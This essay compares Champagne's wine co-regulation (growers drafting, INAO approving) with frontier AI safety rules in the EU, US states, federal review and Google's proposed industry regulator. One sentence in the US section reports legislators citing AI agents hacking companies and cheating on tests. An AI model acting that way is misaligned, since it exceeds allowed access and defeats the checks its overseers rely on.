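# The Champagne model of co-regulation and safety standards for frontier AI

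## The Champagne model and the case for applying it to AI

The Champagne model is a way of regulating an industry in which producers draft detailed production rules and a public authority approves them. The rules then bind every producer who wants to sell under a protected name. The model comes from the sparkling-wine region east of Paris, where a version of it has run since the 1930s. In artificial intelligence, the companies that train the most capable models would draft safety standards, which a public authority could refuse, send back or turn into law. The attraction is fairly obvious, since those companies know more than any government about how their models work, and many of their safety commitments are still promises that each company wrote for itself. It is much less obvious that the conditions that made producers follow the rules in Champagne exist in AI, or that anyone could create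 them.

### Growers and houses

Two groups make champagne. The growers (*vignerons*) tend the vines, and most of them sell their grapes. The houses (*maisons*), firms such as Moët & Chandon and Veuve Clicquot, buy grapes, make and blend the wine and sell it under their own brands. Comité Champagne's *La filière champagne*, a set of trade figures for 2025, lists 16,460 growers, 120 cooperatives and 410 houses. The growers farm 90% of the 34,200-hectare vineyard, while the houses ship more than 72% of the wine. Shipments in 2025 totaled 266 million bottles, worth €5.7 billion. The houses therefore need the growers' grapes and the growers need the houses' customers, but they have opposite interests in the price of grapes.

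### From fraud to law

In the late nineteenth century, a merchant in Champagne could buy cheap wine elsewhere, make it sparkle and sell it as champagne. The region's merchants had been suing producers in other parts of France over the name since the 1840s, and in 1889 France's highest court sided with them, as Barrère recounts in *A Strange Story* (2010). The ruling did little to stop fraud within Champagne. The leading houses formed a union in the 1880s whose statutes obliged members to buy their wine in the Marne department and, to a lesser extent, in neighbouring Aisne, but no law required other merchants to do the same, as Meloni and Swinnen point out in *Trade and Terroir* (2018). Merchants brought in wine from the Loire, the south of France and even Algeria. Union des Maisons de Champagne's *Revolution in the Vineyards*, the houses' own history of the period, acknowledges that the larger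 houses condemned the fraud for a long time but did nothing to stop it.

Growers bore much of the cost of the fraud, in unsold grapes and low prices. In August 1904 they formed a federation of 31 local unions to fight it. The federation became the Syndicat général des vignerons (SGV) in 1919. Growers and houses then lobbied together for a legal boundary, and in December 1908 a decree reserved the Champagne name for wine from most of the Marne and part of the Aisne. The agriculture ministry had asked a local commission for a proposal, and 28 of the commission's 53 deputies came from the Marne, by Meloni and Swinnen's count. The boundary excluded the Aube, to the south, whose growers had long sold wine to Marne merchants.

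After a run of bad years, most districts had no harvest in 1910. In January 1911 growers at Damery, a village in the Marne, threw a wagonload of wine into the river and ransacked a merchant's cellars. Parliament responded in February by requiring labelling, transport papers showing origin, and separate storage for wine from outside the region. Growers in the Marne were delighted, but those in the Aube were furious. When the Senate seemed to retreat from the boundary on 11 April, thousands of Marne growers rioted. At Ay they burned down two Champagne houses, Ayala and Bissinger, that had no part in the fraud. According to the Union des Maisons de Champagne, 40,000 troops occupied the vineyards until the harvest.

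The government then tried to compromise by giving the Aube a separate label, "Champagne second zone", which neither side wanted. In the 1920s the courts ruled for the Aube, and a 1927 law let its growers use the Champagne name if they accepted stricter rules on grape varieties, yields and methods.

Until then the fight had mostly been about place. A decree-law of 30 July 1935 created the controlled appellation, a protected place name that only producers who follow its production rules may use. It also created the national committee that became INAO, the public institute that now examines those rules, as Humbert (2011) describes in a thesis on its history. Champagne received its own controlled appellation in 1936. In 1941, during the German occupation, a law set up the region's other main body, now the Comité Champagne, which joined growers and houses in one organisation under government auspices.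 It set the price of grapes until 1990, according to Robinson (2006) in the *Oxford Companion to Wine*.

### Two tracks

Champagne's rules are made on two tracks, though short descriptions tend to merge these bodies, as if a single committee of producers wrote all the rules and the state countersigned them.

The SGV drafts the specification (*cahier des charges*), the legal text that lists what a producer must do. INAO's national committee then examines it and votes on it before the French government gives it legal force. The 2010 decree approving the specification cites two opinions from the SGV and a proposal from an INAO committee.

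The Comité Champagne decides the yearly supply limit, with the state's consent. Its council has 13 representatives of the growers, 13 of the houses and 3 of the brokers who work between them, and it operates under a government commissioner, the regional prefect, according to Comité Champagne's *Rapport d'activité 2024*. In July 2024 growers and houses agreed on a limit of 10,000 kilograms of grapes per hectare for champagne to be sold. The Comité decided the following season's supply on 23 July 2025, and ministers made the decision compulsory on 1 December (French Ministry of Agriculture notice, 2025).

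The same people are involved in both tracks. Maxime Toubart, president of the SGV, is co-president of the Comité with the president of the houses' union (Wine Industry Advisor, *U.S. Champagne Shipments Reach 26.4 Million Bottles in 2025*, 2026). But anyone who wants to copy the model has to say which track they mean. A rule about how to make a product is a standard, while an agreement among competitors about how much to sell is, in most industries, a cartel unless a law permits it. In AI, the nearest counterpart of the specification would be a rule on how to test and secure a model. The counterpart of the supply limit would be a joint decision to slow down, which raises quite different legal problems.

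### Co-regulation and its neighbours

Both tracks are forms of co-regulation, in which an industry drafts or applies rules and a public authority gives them legal force. Writers also use the term loosely, sometimes for almost any cooperation between firms and regulators. The narrower meaning is more useful because it requires both that the industry does the work collectively and that the result binds firms that never agreed to it.

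Under voluntary self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules and no law enforces them. The houses' promise to buy only local wine was voluntary, and it failed because the merchants doing the damage had not made it. Voluntary rules do sometimes work. Barrère reports that in 1924 growers and merchants agreed to replace poor vines with better ones; the growers' union published the names of those who had not replanted, and merchants stopped buying their grapes. The agreement worked because the growers depended on those sales.

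Under direct regulation, the state writes the rules. Officials may consult the industry at length, but they decide what the rules contain and answer for them. Champagne came closest to this with the "second zone" of 1911, which is not an encouraging example, although the quarrel was bad enough that any boundary might have failed.

People most easily confuse co-regulation with enforced self-regulation, which the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in 1982 and developed with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under enforced self-regulation, each firm writes a rulebook fitted to its operations, and a public agency approves it or sends it back for strengthening. The firm's internal compliance staff do most of the day-to-day enforcement, the agency checks on the staff, and breaking the approved rules is an offence. Braithwaite thought this would produce rules that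 fit the firm and keep up with changes in its business. He also acknowledged that the agency has to read and approve a great many rulebooks, and that a firm may draft its own with loopholes in mind.

In Champagne, one specification covers more than 16,000 growers, and a separate rulebook for each would be unworkable. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so the burden of reading separate rulebooks is a much weaker objection there. Enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, is therefore a serious alternative to the Champagne model rather than a variant of it.

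### Frontier developers and what they promise

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies and some outside bodies run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might check whether a model can give useful help to someone making a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a practice network. A successful break-in shows that the model has the ability, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt or better tools might have let it succeed.

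Most of the leading developers have also published safety frameworks. Typically, the company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, sets thresholds, and says what safeguards it will add, or what it will hold back, if a model crosses them. Anthropic published the first well-known example in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Each company drafts its own framework and can revise it. The frameworks therefore look like the first step of Braithwaite's scheme without the approving agency. To reach the Champagne model, the developers would need to agree on a common text, and a public authority would need the power to refuse it.

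### Five premises

The case for making that move rests on five claims.

1. The industry knows what a workable rule needs.
2. The state can refuse a draft and obtain a better one.
3. A firm that breaks the rule loses something it cannot do without.
4. An inspector can tell whether a firm has met the rule.
5. The drafters' interests lead them to protect the public, or the procedure corrects them where they do not.

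The argument depends on all of these conditions. If the industry has no special knowledge, there is little reason to let it draft the rules. If the state cannot refuse a draft, approval is a formality. If breaches carry no serious penalty or cannot be detected, the approved rule is voluntary in practice. If nothing aligns or corrects the drafters' interests, the law enforces whatever suits them.

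Champagne's history supports the claim about knowledge quite well. In December 1905 the merchants' union sent the government a long study in which it asked for special transport certificates, compulsory labelling and separate cellars for outside wine. The growers backed these requests and also asked for declarations of harvests and stocks, to make checking easier. Much of this became law between 1907 and 1911. The merchants and growers knew exactly how the cheating worked, but the problem they had to solve was establishing where a wine came from, and methods for doing that already existed. AI developers know their own systems better than outsiders do, but that doesn't mean they know how to make a very capable model safe. Rules based on their knowledge could therefore be workable but insufficient.

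The evidence that the state can reject proposals is weaker. From 1935, a special subcommittee for Champagne could propose yearly changes to production standards and minimum grape prices, and the agriculture ministry, in Barrère's account, "always validated them". The proposals may have been good, the drafters may have learned what the ministry would accept, or the ministry may not really have been checking. The unbroken record of approval is consistent with all three explanations, so it cannot show that the state could have obtained something better.

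Champagne's penalties look very strong. The region was the first in French wine to set a maximum yield, and a producer who exceeded it lost the right to the name. A 1934 law had already banned making any other sparkling wine in the area, so the producer could not switch to one. Land prices give a rough idea of what was at stake. Barrère puts a hectare of Champagne vineyard at €829,000, against €131,000 in Alsace, the next most expensive region on his list. An AI developer has no shared name to lose, because its customers buy a particular company's model. The penalty would have to be the loss of something else, such as permission to sell.

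Vineyards are also easier to inspect than AI models. The Champagne specification allows eight established grape varieties and one on trial, four methods of pruning, and a minimum of 15 months in the cellar for ordinary champagne or 36 for a vintage wine, according to Comité Champagne's *L'appellation d'origine contrôlée Champagne*. An inspector can identify a vine and read a cellar record. It is harder to certify that a model will not help a novice build a weapon, because a model that fails to do so in a test may still have the ability.

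The claim about interests seems the most doubtful of the five, even for wine. The trade presented its rules as protection for consumers. Barrère argues that they also guaranteed "monopolistic rents", or profits producers earned because the law kept rivals out, and that the great houses used the crisis to impose their own strategy on everyone else. Meloni and Swinnen find it hard to establish whether the complaints about quality were real or mostly political arguments. Fraud did cheat drinkers, but the boundary also enriched the producers inside it.

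Champagne producers had one strong reason to care about the drinker, because a bad bottle damaged the name they all sold under. A scandal would also hurt an AI developer, but the worst harms people fear from AI, such as an engineered epidemic or a loss of control over a powerful system, would fall mostly on people who were never its customers, and would exceed any sales the developer lost. An AI version of the model would therefore rely more on its procedure for correction. In Champagne, a commission with a Marne majority drew a boundary that suited the Marne, and correcting it took 19 years, with riots, lawsuits and a new act of parliament.

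## How a Champagne production rule is drafted and approved

The SGV, INAO and the government have taken well over a year to make each recent change to the Champagne specification, even changes that hardly anyone outside the region would notice.

### What the specification regulates

Most of the text deals with measurable things. INAO's *Cahier des charges de l'appellation d'origine contrôlée « Champagne »* (2026) limits the distance between rows of vines to 2 metres and the number of buds left after pruning to 18 per square metre. It bans irrigation and requires pickers to bring in whole bunches, which rules out machines that shake the berries off the vine. The grapes must have at least 143 grams of sugar per litre of juice, and a producer may take 102 litres of clear juice for champagne from every 160 kilograms of grapes. The text also sets a base yield of 12,400 kilograms of grapes per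 hectare and a ceiling of 15,500, and leaves the yearly supply limit to the Comité Champagne.

The rules on pressing go further. A press must hold between 2,000 and 12,000 kilograms. At a site with the higher of two grades of approval, grapes may fall no more than one metre into the press, or two metres at some older installations. Much champagne is white wine made from black grapes, and damaged skins colour the juice. People who press grapes for a living therefore care how far the grapes fall, but an official drafting rules from Paris would probably not have thought to limit the drop.

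A few provisions are much looser, so an inspector has to use judgement. For example, growers must keep their vines in a good general state of cultivation, and winemakers must follow "local, fair and constant" custom.

### From the growers' union to the ministers

A rule change begins inside the SGV. INAO recognises the union as Champagne's *organisme de défense et de gestion*, the body responsible for the specification, and only that body can propose amendments, according to The Drinks Business. The houses take part in the discussions but cannot propose amendments. The union also decides when to send a proposal to INAO. Vinetur (2024) reported that by mid-2024 the union had approved a change to the rules on bottle caps internally but had not sent it to INAO, and that its president, Toubart, wanted more discussion first.

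Once the SGV has settled its position, the procedure that INAO sets out runs roughly as follows.

1. The SGV talks to INAO's local staff, who advise on the draft. It then files its reasons, along with a copy of the current specification that shows every proposed change.
2. INAO's regional wine committee looks at the file, and a national standing commission decides whether to open an examination.
3. A commission of inquiry studies the proposal with INAO's staff. The plan for inspecting the new rules takes shape at the same time.
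4. INAO's national committee for wine votes on the draft.
5. INAO publishes the draft and invites objections.
6. The national committee considers the objections and decides what to do about them.
7. Ministers approve the final text by order, and France notifies the European Union.

The objection stage, or national opposition procedure, lasts two months. INAO's *Ongoing national opposition proceedings* includes a 2026 notice for Jasnières, another French wine appellation, that invites reasoned objections from anyone with a legitimate interest and makes the draft available online or by appointment. Objectors may address only the passages that the draft changes, which INAO marks in bold or strikethrough. A vineyard's neighbour who can show a legitimate interest could therefore object that a proposed spraying rule is too weak, but could not use the procedure to request a rule on a subject that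 the SGV's proposed changes do not cover.

The committee can also approve a text that outsiders dislike. Producers of 36 wines with protected geographical indications, a looser kind of place name, wanted to make sparkling versions. INAO held the objection procedure and recommended approval, and ministers signed orders for the wines in 2011. Producers of crémant, a competing group of French sparkling wines, called the result unfair competition and considered going to France's highest administrative court, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 130694*, a deputy's question with the agriculture minister's reply.

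The last step, at EU level, is usually a formality because the EU treats most amendments as "standard", which means that France decides and then informs the European Commission. An amendment needs the EU's own approval only if it changes the protected name or the category of product, threatens the link between the wine and its region, or adds restrictions on marketing.

### The people who vote

The national committee, which approves the rule, includes members of the wine trade, representatives of government departments and outside experts, some of whom speak for consumers. The trade members are unpaid, according to INAO.

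Having growers from other regions on the committee has advantages. They know what pruning involves and can tell a genuine difficulty from an excuse. They also gain little from a lax rule in Champagne, and may even compete with its producers. But committee members' own regions will bring amendments to the same committee, so they may not want to set a precedent for harsh treatment. This concern is based on their incentives, not on a documented failing. Still, INAO's check on the private lobby is only partly governmental.

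INAO is also short of staff. In March 2026 it told producers' bodies that each could file only one amendment request per specification in any 12 months, and only after the previous amendment had taken effect. Its reasons included budget restrictions, falling staff numbers and a wish for fewer small, successive changes. Champagne is a fair example of such changes, since the national committee approved packages of amendments in February 2022, September 2023, September 2024 and June 2026.

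### The herbicide ban

In 2018, the leaders of the growers and the houses announced the goal of a herbicide-free Champagne by 2025, according to wein.plus' *Champagne glyphosate ban between the rows of vines is coming*. The announcement, made at a meeting of the region's viticultural association, had no legal force.

By early 2022 both leaders thought it very unlikely that the region would reach the goal. Toubart then told the SGV's annual meeting that the specification would not require giving up herbicides, according to IWFS Toronto's *Champagne's Herbicide Sprays*. David Chatillon, who became president of the houses' union that spring, later said that people had misunderstood the 2018 statement, which had set an objective.

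The specification at that time had a much narrower rule, which banned the use of pre-emergence herbicides (those that stop weeds from coming up) between the rows. Growers could still spray weeds that had already appeared. The February 2022 draft, INAO's *Cahier des charges de l'appellation d'origine contrôlée « Champagne »* (2022), includes this rule and adds a requirement to keep plants growing between the rows from 30 November to 31 January. The September 2023 draft did not change the herbicide rule.

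The SGV then changed its mind and proposed a ban on all herbicides between the rows, except biocontrol products (weedkillers based on natural substances or mechanisms) that the authorities had approved. Toubart called this an important decision, in line with the goal of ending herbicide use completely. He wanted the ban in place for the 2025 growing season.

INAO's national committee considered the proposal on 25 and 26 June 2024 and told the SGV to reformulate it. David Gaudinat, the union's vice-president for technical affairs, explained that INAO's staff wanted more detail so that internal and external inspectors could check the rule. An inspector who finds dead grass between two rows, for example, cannot tell by looking whether a permitted product killed it. The proposed wording also didn't specify where a row ended and the space between rows began.

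Eleven weeks later, on 11 September 2024, the committee approved a new version. INAO's *Cahier des charges de l'appellation d'origine protégée « Champagne »* (2024) shows that the SGV had replaced the ban with a distance limit, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. Growers may use chemical weedkillers only within 40 centimetres of the vine row on either side. The new version no longer includes the exception for biocontrol products.

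The rule is clearer, but it may not be as strict as the proposal it replaced. Each gap between rows has vines on both sides, so a grower may treat up to 80 centimetres of its width. That is 40% of the ground where rows are 2 metres apart, just over half where they are 1.5 metres apart, and more in narrower plantings. The new rule is stricter than the old one because it stops growers from spraying the middle of the gap with products that kill growing weeds. But the SGV had originally promised no herbicides at all, and then none between the rows.

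France notified the EU of the approved change on 20 March 2026. *Publication of the communication of an approved standard amendment* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) describes the change as a move "in the direction of a total ban" between rows. It does not give the date of the ministerial order, so the rule may have applied to French growers some months before the notification.

The text that the national committee approved on 18 June 2026 keeps the 40-centimetre rule but would change others. It would add two grape varieties, Serelis and Orellis, to the one that growers may already plant on a trial basis, while keeping the combined limit for trial varieties at 5% of a holding. It would also bring forward the deadline for tying vines to their wires. In zones designated by the prefect, growers would have to pull up vines with symptoms of phytoplasma yellows, a group of infectious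 diseases, by 31 March after the harvest. These changes still had to go through the objection procedure.

The June 2026 text includes a table of the main points for inspectors to check. It lists pruning, harvest dates, yields and the use of compost, but not the herbicide strip, even though INAO had insisted on new wording so that inspectors could check it. The separate inspection plan may well cover the strip.

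### Wider rows

The change to vine spacing is a more favourable example of the procedure. Until 2022, rows could be no more than 1.5 metres apart, and the distance between rows plus the distance between vines in a row could not exceed 2.5 metres. The trade tested wider spacing in long field trials. The SGV then asked INAO to raise the limits to 2 metres and 3 metres respectively, and the committee agreed in February 2022.

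INAO would have had difficulty working out the new numbers by itself. Wine from newly planted vines cannot carry the Champagne name until the second year after planting, and one or two harvests give little evidence of how a vineyard will cope with frost, drought or disease. A trial therefore needs many years and land inside the Champagne boundary, and growers and their technical bodies have both. A government research institute could in principle do the same work, but it would have to acquire vineyards at Champagne prices.

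The reasoning is clearer in the record of an earlier trial. From the 2007 harvest to the end of the 2011–12 season, Champagne tested a higher base yield. The trade then asked to make the increase permanent, from 10,400 to 12,400 kilograms per hectare (European Commission, *Demande d'une nouvelle modification*, 2016). In its request, the trade attributed the rise to better plants, better disease control and a changing climate, and said that the quality of the wine had not suffered. This may all be correct, but the producers who asked for the change stood to gain from a limit almost a fifth higher, and wine quality is partly a matter of opinion. INAO therefore had reason to be careful with the producers' knowledge, though it was valuable.

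The agency does have some control over how producers gather such evidence. INAO (2023) lays out a procedure for setting up and monitoring trials of new practices, which replaced one from 1999. For trial grape varieties, INAO signs an agreement with the SGV and the producers involved. Helping to set the terms of a trial puts the agency in a much better position to judge the evidence than if it saw only the results.

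### How long a change takes

The published drafts and EU notices allow a comparison of three packages. The times below begin with the national committee's vote, so they leave out the SGV's internal debates and the commission of inquiry's work.

| Main changes | National committee's vote | Notice to the EU | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider vine spacing; winter plant cover | 9–10 February 2022 | 31 March 2023 | Nearly 14 months |
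| Larger reserve of stored wine; new rules for transferring wine between bottles | 7 September 2023 | 1 October 2024 | Nearly 13 months |
| 40-centimetre herbicide strip; one new permanent grape variety | 11 September 2024 | 20 March 2026 | 18 months |

The Official Journal of the European Union published the notices for the two earlier packages as *Publikacja informacji dotyczącej zatwierdzenia zmiany standardowej w specyfikacji produktu* (2023) and *Publication of a communication of approval of a standard amendment* (2024). The rules can take effect in France before the Journal publishes the notice. Ministers approved the vine-spacing package on 30 November 2022, less than ten months after the committee's vote, according to INAO's *Cahier des charges de l'appellation d'origine contrôlée « Champagne »* (2023).

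For the herbicide rule, 21 months passed between the committee's request for new wording and the notice to the EU. Redrafting took less than three of those months, so INAO could save more time by shortening the other steps.

Rules can be changed faster in an emergency. The heatwaves of summer 2026 increased the sugar in the grapes and therefore their potential alcohol. *Champagne eases rules on alcohol content* (Bhowmik, 2026) reported on 16 September that France had agreed to raise the cap on champagne's strength temporarily from 13% to 15%. The order appeared on 28 October and covers wines from that harvest bottled in 2027 (24matins, *Champagne*, 2026). INAO's limit of one request a year does not apply to temporary changes of this kind. However, the fast track is meant for adjusting an existing number that the weather has made unworkable, not for writing a new kind of rule.

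### What INAO can refuse and what it can demand

In the herbicide case, INAO's committee sent a draft back, and the SGV returned with one that an inspector could apply. This is better evidence of the state's power to refuse than the ministry's unbroken run of approvals in the 1930s.

But the union described the committee's objection as being about inspection. Toubart and Gaudinat both said the redraft clarified the rule without changing its aim, and there is no sign that INAO asked for a stricter rule. Its intervention may have made the rule more lenient, because the SGV had to define the space between the rows and chose a definition that leaves plenty of room for spraying. One successful demand for clearer wording is fairly weak evidence that INAO could win an argument about a rule's substance.

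An approval can also come with conditions. After frost destroyed much of the 2021 crop, the SGV asked for a higher yield ceiling for the 2022 harvest, 16,500 kilograms per hectare instead of 15,500. The approval in the European Commission's *Communication de la modification temporaire «Champagne»* (2023) set five conditions:

- Officially recognised bad weather had cut the region's 2021 yield by at least 20% against the previous five-year average.
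- The region's precautionary stocks had fallen by at least 35% as a result.
- The increase was no more than 7% of the normal ceiling, or 5 hectolitres.
- The inspection plan provided for stricter checks on the quality of the harvest.
- Everything above the normal ceiling went into the precautionary stocks.

These are serious terms, and they prevented growers from treating a bad year as an excuse to sell more wine straight away.

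INAO has much less power to introduce a rule that producers have not proposed. Its amendment procedure starts with a request from the producers' body, and INAO has no way to start one itself. The 2026 reform gives it slightly more room. According to INAO's *Application du délai de 12 mois glissants* (2026), a commission of inquiry's remit may now expand to include subjects that were not in the original request, particularly those that come up in its discussions with the producers' body. The SGV can file at most once a year, so it has a reason to accept an addition rather than lose the whole package. It is too early to know whether INAO will use this to press for rules that growers dislike.

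INAO's long review of which plots qualify for the Champagne name suggests some caution. On 27 February 2025 the SGV, the growers' union, asked INAO to suspend the work, according to a question in the Assemblée nationale. In October 2026 INAO kept the existing boundary in the face of opposition from established growers and an uncertain market, according to Vinetur's *Francia paraliza la revisión del mapa de la denominación Champagne* (2026). Vinetur's *La Champagne paraliza la revisión del mapa de su denominación* (2026) credited the union with the postponement. There may have been good reasons not to expand the vineyard in such a market, but INAO stopped its own project as the union had wanted.

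If INAO refuses an amendment, the old specification stays in force. This gives INAO strong leverage when producers want to relax a rule, as they did with vine spacing, yields and alcohol, because they get nothing until INAO is satisfied. But INAO has little leverage when the public wants a tighter rule. If the committee had rejected the herbicide proposal outright as too weak, growers could have kept spraying weeds between the rows under the old text.

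The French state can also legislate without waiting for the SGV. The 2016 request mentions a ban on treating vineyards by helicopter, which the state imposed without the trade having asked for it. Growers on steep slopes responded by asking for wider paths between some rows so that suitable machines could get through, and the specification now allows these wider paths.

An authority with INAO's powers would face the same difficulty with AI developers. They would have little reason to revise a rejected draft quickly if they could keep releasing models under their existing frameworks in the meantime. If they instead needed an approved standard before releasing a new model, every day of delay would set them back, and the authority could hold out for a better draft.

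## Who drafts and who approves AI safety rules today

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a frontier developer to meet an approved safety standard before releasing a model. Both have arrangements that resemble some part of the Champagne procedure. To compare them, it helps to ask who drafts the rule, who approves it, whom it binds, and what happens to a company that breaks it. In Champagne, the SGV drafts the production rules, INAO and ministers approve them, and they bind everyone who sells under the Champagne name. A producer who breaks them can lose the right to use the name.

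### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that most or all frontier models exceed. Suppliers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act covers these duties in about a page, and a code of practice supplies the detail.

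The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They took comments from about 1,000 participants over several drafts and held separate workshops with the model companies, which did not write the code themselves. The final text appeared in July 2025. On 1 August the Commission and a board of national representatives concluded that following it was an adequate way to comply with the AI Act.

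Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the code as evidence that they meet the Act's duties. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must show the Commission in some other way that they meet them.

Under the safety chapter, companies still do a good deal of the drafting. Each signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk and explains which it will accept. The framework must cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Before releasing a model, the signatory sends the AI Office a report on why it considers the risks acceptable. It usually needs outside evaluators too, but not if the model is at least as safe as one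 it has already assessed, or if the company cannot find anyone qualified. The AI Office can question the report, but the company doesn't have to wait for its approval. The code therefore combines the Champagne model with Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, with a common text that sets out what each company's own rulebook must contain.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

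Technically, the Commission would be punishing a breach of the Act, not of the code. A signatory that ignores part of the code loses its easiest way to prove compliance, but it could still argue that it met its duty under the Act by other means. The code is therefore less strict than a Champagne specification, which allows no alternative to the 40-centimetre herbicide strip. But it is much stricter than the Champagne houses' voluntary promise of the 1880s, because a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, is still subject to the Act.

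The Commission could also have written common rules itself if the experts had failed to finish the code or the AI Office had found it inadequate, whereas INAO can only refuse a weak proposal. The threat of official rules probably gave the companies some reason to accept a stricter code than they would have chosen, although it is hard to know how much this mattered.

The Act also allows the Commission to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. Unlike the ministerial order that makes a Champagne specification compulsory, this approval probably would not bind a company that never signed the code. EU data protection law uses the same phrase for codes that remain voluntary.

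### European standards

The code is meant to serve until Europe has harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. Two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft them in a joint committee on AI. Company engineers do much of the drafting, alongside academics and representatives of consumers and trade unions. National standards bodies vote on the draft. The Commission then checks the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

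This process is the closest parallel in AI law to the one between the SGV and INAO. People from the industry draft a detailed text, which has no legal effect until a public authority accepts it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. If the standards bodies deliver no standards, or inadequate ones, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications".

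But the standards are optional, and they mostly don't address the risks of frontier AI. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It didn't ask for a standard on whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. A Champagne amendment that takes 18 months to get from INAO's vote to Brussels seems fairly quick by comparison, and it deals with a product that changes much less from year to year than AI does.

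### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law lists topics the framework must cover, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection against theft of the model. The company sets the thresholds itself. It may change its framework, but must publish and explain any important change within 30 days.

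The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has also adopted a law that holds companies to frameworks they write themselves.

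These laws improve on the voluntary frameworks of 2023 by making companies' promises legally binding. But they don't include the agency that approves companies' rules in Braithwaite's scheme. Under the state laws, a company that writes a demanding framework and falls short of it faces more legal risk than one that writes a vague framework and complies. The requirement to publish frameworks partly counters this, because journalists and rival companies can notice a vague framework, but they cannot reject it.

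The lead sponsors of three state frontier AI laws seem far from confident that the problem is under control. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), they call recent reports of AI agents hacking companies and cheating on tests "a warning shot to us all".

### Federal review without published rules

The US government has intervened in particular releases more forcefully than any of these laws suggest. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the government imposed export controls in June 2026 that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Both companies called the demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

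That same month, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to decide which models the review should cover. Developers could give security agencies early access to those models. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

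In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework for these reviews but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only". After the events of June, a developer might well hesitate to decline an invitation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller labs objected to the secrecy. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a coalition of organisations argued that Congress needed to see the framework if it was going to write safeguards into law.

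Classifying the tests is partly justified, because a published test of hacking ability could help both hackers and companies that want to train their models to pass. It is harder to justify keeping the whole procedure secret. INAO opens its drafts to public objection, but companies other than the large developers haven't read the framework, so they cannot object to it.

### Proposals for a self-regulatory organisation

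Developers who disliked improvised interventions had good reason to want written rules, and to prefer rules they had helped write. Several proposals borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google took up the idea two months later.

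Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Its board would combine industry representatives with independent directors. The FARO would write binding rules for its members, subject to the "ultimate veto" of a government agency, perhaps the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a frontier model could be defined as one trained with at least 10^26 operations, until the FARO or the government's standards institute developed a test based on what models can do.

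As written, this proposal is very close to the Champagne model. One industry body would draft a common rule, a public authority could stop it, and the rule would apply to every frontier developer. But a veto may be weaker than INAO's approval. A Champagne rule has no effect until ministers sign an order, while a rule subject only to veto could take effect because the authority was too busy to object. Google's paper does not specify whether the authority would have to approve each rule or could only veto it.

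In its early years, the FARO would look more like the state laws. Each developer would publish its own framework and, before a major release, tell the FARO that it had followed that framework. An auditor would check once a year whether the company had kept to its procedures. The auditor would work from a fixed set of documents, let the company respond to problems before completing the report, and send the report to the FARO in confidence. Auditors might examine the models themselves only after the FARO had adopted detailed standards. Google's reasons for confidentiality are sensible, since an audit could reveal security weaknesses. The paper has no counterpart to INAO's public objection stage, and it specifies no penalty for a member that breaks a rule.

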